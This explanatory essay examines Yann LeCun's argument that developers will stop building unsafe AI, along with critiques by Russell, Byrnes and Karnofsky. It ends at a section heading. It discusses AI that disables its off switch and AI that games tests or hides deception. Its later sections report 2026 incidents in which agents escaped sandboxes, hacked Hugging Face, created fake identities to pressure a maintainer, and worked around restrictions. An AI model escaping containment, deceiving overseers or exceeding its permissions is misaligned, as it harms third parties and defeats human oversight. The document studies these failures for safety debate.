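# "We won't build it if it isn't safe": LeCun's argument and its critics

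## What LeCun said, and what the argument claims

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that today's AI relies on. He, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that research. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could end in catastrophe. LeCun disagrees, partly because he predicts that developers will not build or deploy an AI design if it turns out to be unsafe (the "stopping claim").

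LeCun has worked in the AI industry throughout the debate. During the exchanges of 2019 and 2023, he was chief AI scientist at Facebook, later renamed Meta, and a professor at New York University. He has since founded AMI Labs, which Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes as a Paris company building world models for industry. A world model is a system that learns how its surroundings behave so that it can predict the results of an action.

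An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilization could not recover. A developer is a company, laboratory or state body that trains AI systems. Deployment means releasing a trained system to customers or using it in-house. Large language models (LLMs) learn to predict text, and today's chatbots and agents run on them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. LeCun says there is no such thing as AGI, but he also expects machines to eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, as Leong (2023) points out in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. So the stopping claim does not depend on AI staying weak.

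### The statements, 2019 to 2023

On 26 September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In their account, humans have both because they descend from primates for whom intelligence brought higher rank, whereas machines never went through natural selection and don't need a survival instinct. Intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do", they wrote. Their argument is that the danger does not exist, so it does not depend on anyone noticing a danger and stopping.

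LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a leading voice on AI risk, replied with a mathematical example. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) is a transcript of the thread. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running and to gain power. Russell's example was a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off, with some small probability p, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth R and pressing the button carries no penalty, the agent can expect (1 − p)R by leaving the human alone and R by pressing. Pressing therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, even though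 nobody programmed the agent with hatred or a will to live.

Zador challenged the assumption that pressing the button has no downside, arguing that real humans retaliate and could build guard robots. LeCun instead said he understood the argument perfectly well but that it applied only in a fantasy world where people could design a superintelligent machine and would then give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Of course cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He added, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such."

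This argument already relies on the builders' good sense, though it is not yet the stopping claim. Russell responded with the example of LeCun's own employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and Russell asked why it had needed to stop. The company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since people correct bad side effects when they appear. He then listed what he thought both men accepted: nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of someone inadvertently building a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. Bengio replied that as agents grow more powerful, mistakes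 do more harm and leave less "time and warning to react".

The public argument had intensified by spring 2023. In March, more than a thousand technologists and researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. LeCun opposed the pause and explained why in a recorded conversation with the AI educator Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. On Twitter he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless people halt its development. LeCun held that societies already control superhuman entities, because laws govern corporations. Yudkowsky objected that a corporation is a poor analogy for a superior mind, because adding employees does not produce greater brilliance. LeCun also called a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap from modest to overwhelming capability, "utterly impossible".

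LeCun made the stopping claim in a reply to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause. In the thread, which Leong quotes at length, LeCun wrote that engineers would make AI safe by "iterative refinement", as they had with cars and aeroplanes. He said that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people "but will not wipe out humanity", and that until someone had a semi-credible design, the whole debate was about "the sex of angels". He added that "the worst that can happen" is that researchers fail to find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

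Taken literally, that sentence implies that the worst possible outcome is a cancelled product. It doesn't account for a developer who mistakenly believes a system is safe. LeCun may not have meant it so strictly, since it was a tweet, but he repeated the idea twice that June in front of journalists.

LeCun first made the argument at a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, which Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He granted that machines would one day outsmart people, though not for many years, and said that people would still be able to switch off the data center the machines ran in. He added that if a design turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it".

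The fullest version comes from an interview that Rudyard Griffiths recorded for The Hub ahead of the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto. Griffiths asked how the world could get to AGI without crossing into danger. LeCun said the question contained a fallacy. He argued that AGI "is not going to just emerge"; people will have to build it explicitly, and they can build it to be safe. If that proves impossible, "we're just not going to build it". He also said AGI would not arrive in a single event. Developers would start with systems much less intelligent than humans, keep them in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), and make them smarter step by step. Later he said more simply that "if we realize it doesn't go that way, we just stop".

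In the same interview LeCun said he was "pretty confident" that stopping would not be necessary, because engineers would find a way to make AI safe, as they had with turbojets. He already had a candidate, objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to meet set objectives and cannot act outside built-in constraints. He admitted that nobody had built it and that he did not know whether it worked. Stopping is therefore his fallback if the engineering fails.

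### The Munk Debate

The debate took place on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion, and LeCun argued against it alongside Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.

The two opponents of the motion held different views. Mitchell thought that AI capable of threatening humanity would not exist in the foreseeable future. LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years off, and that people would handle it.

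About 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and support was a few points lower afterwards. Either side could cite that result, but it is weak evidence. One attendee reported that the voting page would not load at the end, so the second count probably came from fewer people, who may not have been representative of the audience.

### Where LeCun stands in 2026

His confidence has not weakened. According to Fortune (2026), he said at Davos in January 2026 that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach. In May he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

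The LeCun phrase people now quote most readily is "zero concerns", from Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, a Fortune interview prompted by that year's incidents with rogue AI agents. Only the headline applies the phrase to extinction. In the body of the article it refers to those incidents, which LeCun blames on bad system design and poor human oversight. Forlini quotes him separately as saying that he is not worried "at all" about extinction. The substance hardly differs, but being unworried about particular accidents and being unworried about the end of humanity are separate positions that need separate evidence.

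On 12 October 2026 LeCun spoke in Seoul against that autumn's calls for a slowdown. He said an AI takeover was science fiction because present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and because AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear suddenly. According to the Korean-language report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also said that AI development is safer than building jet aircraft, provided that people set proper safety standards. That claim depends on somebody writing those standards and everybody following them.

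He added in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. This is milder than what he told The Hub in 2023, when he called these models "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years.

### Four premises

LeCun has never set the argument out formally in any of these exchanges. Written out, it needs something like the following:

1. Advanced AI does not arise by accident. People have to build it deliberately.
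2. Its danger will show before it can do great harm.
3. Developers who see the danger will stop.
4. Everyone else who is able to build it will stop too.

Therefore advanced AI will not cause an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion no longer follows if any one of these premises is false. If a dangerous ability can emerge as a by-product of training a system for something else, no one may ever decide whether to build it. If the danger stays hidden until the system is powerful, developers decide whether to build it without knowing about the danger. If a developer sees the danger but carries on because of money or race dynamics (the pressure to cut safety work lest a rival get there first), the warning has no effect. And if one laboratory stops while another continues, the other still builds the dangerous system, a little later.

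The uncertainty in the premises also compounds. If each of the four has a 95% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all of them are true is about 81% (0.95⁴). The other 19% is the chance that the stopping claim fails to rule out disaster. The chance of disaster itself could be lower, since a system that nobody checked could still turn out harmless. In the 2019 thread, Bengio guessed that the two camps differed on how high such a probability must be. He thought LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% probability of fixing misaligned objectives, while Russell would not, given the stakes.

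LeCun has said something in support of the first three premises, but the universal one is only implied by the word "we". When Griffiths asked him about people who *want* to do harm, LeCun said that the good people are more numerous and better funded and will have the more powerful AI, not that the others would stop. His answer relies on defence by the majority instead of restraint by everyone. That is reasonable in general, but it works badly in the one situation the stopping claim is meant for. If responsible developers have stopped because nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, they have no powerful safe AI to defend anyone with. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes essentially this objection in *Munk AI debate* (2023), arguing that good AI cannot hold back bad AI if nobody has worked out how to make good AI.

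LeCun's wording also shifts between not deploying an unsafe system (Twitter) and not building one (Paris and Toronto). Developers can refuse to build an unsafe system only if they recognize the danger from its design or from weaker versions of it. If they refuse only to deploy it, they can build and test it first, which is much easier, but the dangerous system then exists, so testing itself must be safe and the sandbox must contain the system. In-house use counts as deployment too, so a company that withholds a model from customers while its own engineers use it has still deployed it.

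### No threat, or a threat that people will contain

LeCun has said both that there is no threat and that we will see the threat and stop, and the two claims are easy to confuse. The Terminator article is an example of the first. Under the second, a design could turn out to be unsafe, and any reassurance depends entirely on what people do next. Byrnes illustrates the difference with fire. Fires seldom spread through modern cities because fire codes and fire departments prevent it. An outside observer can fairly say that the spread of fire is not much of a problem in practice, but the fire chief has to treat it as an extremely serious one and think about it constantly.

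Byrnes, who puts the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years above 10%, did not think this confusion explained much of the quarrel in Toronto. He put more weight on LeCun's belief that he knows roughly how to build an obedient human-level AI, which Byrnes rejects on technical grounds. Still, as the chief scientist of a large AI developer, LeCun was much closer to the fire chief than to the passer-by. A prediction that developers will contain the danger can reassure the public, but it gives developers no reason to relax, because it comes true only if they do the work.

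One participant in the online discussion of the Yudkowsky exchange argued that anyone who believes people will see the threat and stop should favour measurements that would detect it and institutions able to slow down if it proves large, neither of which is needed by someone who believes there is no threat. On this reading, LeCun and his critics are closer than they sound. Their real disagreement is about how much warning developers would get, and how reliably institutions such as Meta would stop if they never found a way to make AI safe, rather than about corporate law or even the abstract arguments for risk.

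## LeCun's reasons for expecting developers to stop

### Demand for safe machines

LeCun trusts developers partly because he thinks buyers will reject dangerous machines. "If they're dangerous, people will not want them," he told The Hub in 2023, so only people with bad intentions gain by building them. The strongest version of the argument is that safety is a large part of quality in AI, since an assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad assistant. "Safer AI is simply better AI", as LeCun put it in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at the University of Washington. If so, a company has a commercial reason to work on alignment even if its managers never think about human survival.

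Buyers do avoid products that hurt them, but they are much less careful about harm that falls on other people or that nobody can see at the time of purchase. A loss of control over AI could fit both descriptions. A customer whose AI agent has done useful work all year can't tell from that record whether a much stronger version would still follow instructions.

LeCun's own opinion of LLMs provides a fairly direct test. He had called them intrinsically unsafe in the 2023 interview, and his slides from the following January give one reason. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that LLMs "are not controllable"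 and that only a major redesign could fix them. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one, which is doubtful, since a model can correct a mistake a few lines later.

Whether or not LeCun was right about LLMs, companies sold them, and more than a billion people now use AI built largely on them. In the same slides, LeCun presented Meta's LLM, Llama 2, as free for commercial use, along with a chatbot that Meta ran on it inside Messenger and WhatsApp. He had no technical influence on Llama, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a summary of a podcast interview from May 2026. Even so, Meta released a model whose design its chief AI scientist considered unsafe.

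His bet that LLMs would disappear within five years runs until June 2028, so he hasn't lost it. In the May 2026 interview he still called LLMs intrinsically unsafe, and he predicted that the industry would recognize the shift to another approach by early 2027. But even winning the bet wouldn't support the argument from demand much, because he expects LLMs to disappear when something more capable and more controllable replaces them, not because customers become afraid of them.

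LeCun can reply that LLMs are too weak to be a grave danger. He told an audience in April 2026 that these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). If so, calling them "unsafe" means something like unreliable or offensive, and a company that ships an offensive chatbot might still refuse to ship something that could kill everyone. This reply is fair, but it changes the argument. People evidently want somewhat dangerous machines if they are useful enough, so his argument now depends on buyers or developers recognizing when the danger becomes grave.

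LeCun has also had to narrow his claim that current AI is weak. In January 2024 he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things LLMs do badly. In Seoul in October 2026, according to 박, he said that today's AI only replays knowledge humans have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Software development is an important exception because an AI would need that skill to break out of a computer system.

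The other reply is fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), which he mentioned in Seoul. LeCun himself has given a good argument against relying on it. In 2024 he wanted systems that were safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he explained that fine-tuning covers the common questions but leaves out many rarer ones, on which a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly produce nonsense. He was talking about wrong answers rather than dangerous ones, but a safeguard trained in the same way is likely to have the same gap.

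### The turbojet

LeCun would expect engineers to remove a danger even if buyers couldn't spot it. He wrote in his slides that there are infinitely many ways to build an unreliable turbojet, but people use the few good ones. By this reasoning, a long list of ways AI could go wrong proves very little. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he imagined someone in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it and flying it across the ocean without a test flight. In his view, nobody would be that stupid, and nobody will switch on an untested superintelligence either. Airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning that few outsiders could follow.

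This is a good answer to people who think AI must be unsafe because they can easily imagine it failing. It is less effective against critics who think a safe design may exist but worry about what could happen before developers find it. After this passage in the interview, TIME's editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made aviation as safe as it is today. After a plane crash, people are still alive and in charge, so they can recover the wreckage, find the fault and ground the fleet. If an AI system powerful enough to resist correction escapes control, people may be unable to investigate or try again.

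LeCun's formula for LLMs fits this worry better than it fits LLMs. Suppose, for illustration, that developers build ten very powerful systems, one after another, and each has a 1% chance of a failure that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A jet with a 1% chance of crashing on each flight would be a scandal, but its makers could learn from the crashes and build a better one. Developers could not do the same after a failure that left no chance to try again.

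LeCun responds that such scenarios assume the slightest mistake would be catastrophic, and that technology does not develop that way. He expects machines to reach the intelligence of a cat or a dog before they reach ours, so engineers would find faults while they were still minor. This argument depends on his second premise, that danger becomes visible before it can do great harm.

The comparison also holds only if AI developers are as careful as aircraft engineers, and LeCun doesn't seem to think they are. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right,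 but then a leading developer failed to contain an AI that LeCun considers not very clever, and the failure was in ordinary engineering, which he expects to make much cleverer AI safe.

### Nuclear cars, Project Orion and leaded petrol

If the engineering fails, LeCun expects developers to give up, and he offered The Hub two precedents from the 1950s. People seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the US government funded work on a nuclear-powered rocket called Project Orion. He said both held great promise, but work on them stopped because it was "just too dangerous" to have nuclear energy going around everywhere. He mentioned radiation and the spread of nuclear weapons.

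Nuclear-powered cars are a weak example because nobody had a working one to give up. Ford showed a scale model, the Nucleon, in the late 1950s, but a reactor with enough shielding to protect the passengers would have been far too heavy. The United States and the Soviet Union got further with nuclear-powered bombers before abandoning them, but by then long-range missiles and nuclear submarines had removed most of the military reason for having them.

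Orion is a better example, and it partly supports LeCun. The spaceship would have dropped small nuclear bombs behind it and been pushed forward by the blasts. The 4,000-ton reference design needed about 800 bombs to reach orbit, at roughly one per second. Freeman Dyson, one of the two physicists who led the work, was an enthusiast until 1959, when he estimated that the fallout might cause about one extra cancer somewhere on Earth per mission. Physics Today's *Project Orion* reports that he found this unacceptable. This is the behaviour LeCun predicts, since a developer worked out the danger on paper and changed his mind before anyone had built the machine. Dyson's colleagues, however, carried on with somewhat less enthusiasm.

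Money and politics ended Orion. The Pentagon's research agency, which had started funding the project in 1958, withdrew at the end of 1959. NASA decided to keep its civilian space programme non-nuclear for the time being, and the Air Force would help only if somebody found a military use. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and so made it illegal to fly Orion. Dyson told Retro Report that he testified in the Senate for the treaty, "which meant death to Orion". In *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he recalled that, given a choice between the two, he "clearly chose the test ban". The Air Force formally closed the project on 30 June 1965.

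LeCun is right that safety mattered, because fear of fallout was one of the main reasons for the treaty. But governments imposed the restraint on one another after years of testing bombs in the open air, and they could still build bombs and test them underground. LeCun told The Hub that there were "many examples" of promising technologies that people chose not to deploy for safety reasons. According to a chronology by Answers 2000, Dyson wrote in 1965 that Orion was the first major technology in modern history to be "suppressed for political reasons".

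Project A119 would have been a clearer example of developers choosing to stop than the one LeCun used. In 1958 the US Air Force drew up this secret plan to explode a nuclear bomb on the Moon. No treaty forced it to drop the plan. Its officials decided that the risks outweighed the benefits, although they also thought the public would much prefer a Moon landing.

Tegmark, whom The Hub interviewed before the same debate, took his examples of restraint from biology. Biologists declined to clone human beings, although he thinks it would have been very profitable, and they backed the ban on biological weapons in the 1970s. Cloning is probably the best precedent LeCun has, since there were potential customers and the restraint has largely held. Biological weapons are a mixed precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

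Some companies also knew their products were harmful and kept selling them. Workers producing the lead additive for petrol died of lead poisoning in 1924, and companies sold leaded petrol for decades afterwards. It disappeared country by country, mostly because governments restricted it, and drivers in Algeria could still buy it until 2021. Tegmark cites tobacco companies, which also asked the public to trust them, and drug makers, whose medicines killed people before governments required evidence of safety before sale.

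The clearest difference between the two groups is whether anyone was already making money from the technology. No company was selling nuclear cars, whereas leaded petrol and cigarettes had millions of customers. Their harm was slow and hard to trace to any one sale, so the makers could dispute it for years. Most of the abandoned technologies also faced an outside ban or had a good substitute. AI looks more like leaded petrol, because it has a huge market and its makers disagree about the danger.

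An oil executive could expect to survive the harm from leaded petrol, but an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers and their families too. This difference favours LeCun's argument, because it gives developers a stronger motive to stop than anyone had in these historical cases, but only if they believe in the danger, which LeCun himself does not.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun doesn't expect anyone to need these precedents, because he thinks he knows roughly how to make advanced AI safe. In objective-driven AI, a perception module summarizes the current state of the world. The system imagines a sequence of actions, uses a world model to predict the states it would lead to, and scores them. The task objective measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail objectives add a penalty for each predicted state that breaks a safety rule. The system then looks for the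 actions that minimize the total:

task cost (final state) + sum of guardrail costs (every state along the way)

LeCun illustrates his design with a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level of the system plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, lower levels plan the taxi and the walk down to the street, and guardrails apply at every level. A plain LLM produces its words without first searching for the output with the best consequences. Because his design does this search, LeCun thinks guardrails can make it "safe by construction". He told TIME that the system could not produce an output that violated them.

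The guardrails offer less protection than they seem to. They score predicted states, so a harmful plan can pass if the world model is wrong about what an action will do. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem. A penalty also doesn't rule out a harmful plan unless engineers make it large enough to outweigh any gain on the task. Someone must also turn "don't harm people" into a quantity that a computer can calculate.

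Byrnes focused on that last problem in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), a response to the paper in which LeCun described the architecture. The fixed part of that architecture is the "intrinsic cost", a hard-wired module that takes in the state of the world and returns a single number measuring the machine's discomfort. LeCun suggested that it might include hunger, pain, curiosity and social drives such as pleasure in human company.

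Byrnes argues that the first three drives would push the machine towards disobedience. If hunger means a low battery, and humans might refuse to recharge it, the machine can reduce its expected hunger by making sure they cannot stop it from recharging. Russell's coffee example involves the same incentive. Byrnes thinks deleting those drives would not be enough, because the system may need curiosity to learn, and a harmless goal such as designing a better solar cell also creates that incentive.

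The social drives are supposed to have the opposite effect, but Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write them. LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on the subject, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for whether a nearby human is happy, praising the robot, or in pain. Engineers train a neural network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it, and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. Under this method, a room of people strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the robot for keeping it running, could get perfect ratings.

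Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would do exactly this, but he worries that a planner searching a vast range of possibilities for the highest score will tend to find plans that score well without doing what its designers intended. The system also relies on a second, trained module to estimate a plan's future cost, and that estimate can go wrong in the same way when the plan is unlike anything in the module's experience. A better planner would make both problems worse because it would find more of these cases.

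LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is not as difficult as people make out, because it resembles designing laws for people. But legislatures amend a law when someone finds a loophole, whereas LeCun's paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it. This keeps the machine from corrupting the intrinsic cost, but people can't correct it either, though LeCun said in 2019 that they must be able to change a machine's objectives when bad effects emerge. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested reading "immutable" to mean that engineers change the module only between versions, slowly and cautiously. That seems sensible, as long as the current version lets them replace it.

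LeCun also wants the main AI platforms to be open source, with guardrails that everyone shares. Anyone who can edit such a system's code can presumably remove its guardrails, so they protect people only from users who keep them in place.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a direct reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture, H-JEPA, that might meet Byrnes's objections. It concedes that the design is not provably safe, but adds that the mainstream alternatives aren't either. This is a reasonable defence of working on LeCun's design instead of LLMs, but it gives much less support to his confidence that stopping will never be necessary.

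Byrnes thinks the problem may well have a solution, since human brains work in a roughly similar way and humans are sometimes kind. He objects to leaving it until last, because researchers could then end up with a recipe for powerful, callous AI, perhaps one they have already published, before anyone knows how to build a friendly one. He would halt the rest of the programme until somebody has solved this part, whereas LeCun would halt it if the design turned out to be unsafe. Until somebody shows whether the design is safe, developers would have to wait under Byrnes's rule but could continue under LeCun's.

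## Whether the danger would be seen in time

LeCun's rule works only if developers find out that a design is unsafe while they can still stop. He thinks they would. He told reporters in Paris that people are "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). He said the idea that somebody could stumble into superintelligence and lose control of it before noticing was "not the way anything works in the world".

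### Gradual progress, sandboxes and the off switch

LeCun's plan is to make AI smarter step by step, in sandboxes with an off switch, so that faults show up before they can do much damage. Given the state of the technology in 2023, developers seemed to have plenty of time. He told The Hub that even keeping the best AI system running for an hour without crashing was hard.

*Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the Toronto debate, sympathetically reads this as a different approach to safety, in which researchers learn by building and testing, and suggests it may be the most realistic path. That view is reasonable, since nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. Bengio answered in the debate that LeCun's proposals for making AI safe showed that he, too, thought there was a problem to fix.

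Small steps help only if the dangerous abilities also arrive in small steps. Griffiths reminded Tegmark that LeCun had compared current AI to a rat's brain, and Tegmark replied that rats cannot translate English into Chinese. AI's abilities advance at different rates rather than rising together from rat to cat to human level. A system can fail at things a cat finds easy and still be very good at software, as the exceptions LeCun made in Seoul suggest.

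Abilities can also appear without anyone planning them. LeCun told The Hub that very large language models have properties that are "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the July attack, gives a clearer example. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes this training carried over to agents that had no team tools. Those agents found their own ways to exchange messages with agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

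More simply, someone has to know when to use the off switch, and it has to reach every copy of the model. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to selected researchers, but the whole model soon leaked online, as Kahn recounts. Meta could have turned off every data center it owned without affecting those copies. LeCun favours releasing models openly, which leaves no single switch.

### Why a good test result can mislead

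Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy and husband of Anthropic's president, sets out the critics' case in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wishes AI safety were like car safety. Carmakers crash-test cars, and drivers try them out on quiet roads. These tests give a fairly good idea of how the cars will do in traffic, and if they miss a problem, the result is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. LeCun expects AI to be much the same, but Karnofsky doubts it will be.

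One of his reasons is named after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean until investigators found that he had doped throughout his career. If developers catch an AI system deceiving them, change its training, and then catch it less often, the system may have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection. The test results could look the same either way.

Another analogy comes from *King Lear*. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would get his kingdom, and two of them showed their contempt once they had it. Developers test an AI system while they can still modify it or shut it down, but they most need to know how it will behave if it ever gets the chance to stop them. Karnofsky compares this problem with Volkswagen, whose cars switched on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests. He guesses that regulators caught the company partly by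 testing cars on the road. An equivalent test would be unsafe for an AI system that might be able to overpower everyone.

Karnofsky also worries that people can't yet test the systems they fear. When he wrote the essay, AI was mostly too weak to deceive or manipulate its supervisors, so he compared safety research to studying human medicine using only mice. Nobody has experience with systems far more capable than people, so methods that worked up to human level could fail beyond it without any visible sign.

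All this makes passing a test weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a car, especially if the AI can recognize the test, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will be dangerous. Karnofsky lists research that might help, such as examining a network's internal workings and deliberately training deceptive systems while they are still too weak to do much harm.

Karnofsky considered the mouse problem temporary, and it has already partly gone away. In 2026 agents tried to deceive real people to finish a task, so researchers can now study that behaviour directly, as LeCun would hope. Karnofsky's concern was that by the time researchers could do this, companies might already be putting huge numbers of copies of such systems to work.

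### How much risk gets past a test

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of designs are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 designs, 500 are dangerous, and 50 of them pass. Of the 9,500 safe designs, 9,025 pass. About 0.55% of the 9,075 designs that pass are therefore dangerous.

That is far better than 5%. But if developers release 40 designs that have passed, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

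1 − (1 − 0.0055)⁴⁰ ≈ 20%

Without the test, the risk would be about 87%, so the test is well worth having. But the risk depends heavily on what share of dangerous designs the test catches, and Karnofsky gives reasons to doubt that number. Catching 99% of them would lower the risk from 20% to about 2%, while catching only half would raise it to about 66%.

Developers also usually change a design that fails and test it again, rather than throw it away. If the changes don't remove the danger, and each new version has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests, a dangerous design is more likely than not to pass within seven attempts.

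LeCun's best reply to the example is that it leaves out whether the failure is reversible. "Dangerous" could describe a system that leaks private data until its developer fixes it, or one that nobody can ever bring back under control. If only one dangerous design in a hundred would fail irreversibly, the 20% falls to about 0.2%, though that may still be too high when everyone's life is at stake.

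The cases are unlikely to be independent, either, because companies use similar methods and tests. If each of the 40 designs still has a 0.55% chance of being dangerous, shared blind spots make it less likely that any is dangerous, but more likely that several are if one is. The example also starts counting at release, but a system can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

### The incidents of 2026

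In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards in a sandbox without direct internet access. They escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable model involved as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, so a decision not to release it would not have prevented the break-in.

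There had been signs for weeks. According to OpenAI, an agent gained internet access against the rules on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such activity in late May. But the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what it meant. They closed some of the holes, and the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

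OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and 54 days after that first unauthorized connection. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it publicly. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered three days later that its own agents were the attackers.

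The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

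This activity began on 25 July. A general security monitor did not flag it until 28 July, about three days later, but staff then shut down every run within an hour.

AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. They attacked less, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. This looks like the Lance Armstrong problem in real data. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may behave better only because they detect a test, and we can't tell which from the lower attack rate alone.

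OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only after spotting a gap in its search in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies the model in that case as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the time anyone knew what it had done, AISI had tested a later model, Mythos 5. Gradual progress gives much less warning if developers discover one model's faults after its successors are running. More reassuringly, Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

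Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder behaviour. For instance, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

The settings were more ordinary too. A Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the detailed cases arose in tasks such as web search, scientific analysis and form filling, which had nothing to do with hacking. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and went around the restriction instead of stopping. Detection could still be slow. In July, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.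 The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

### Were they "totally preventable"?

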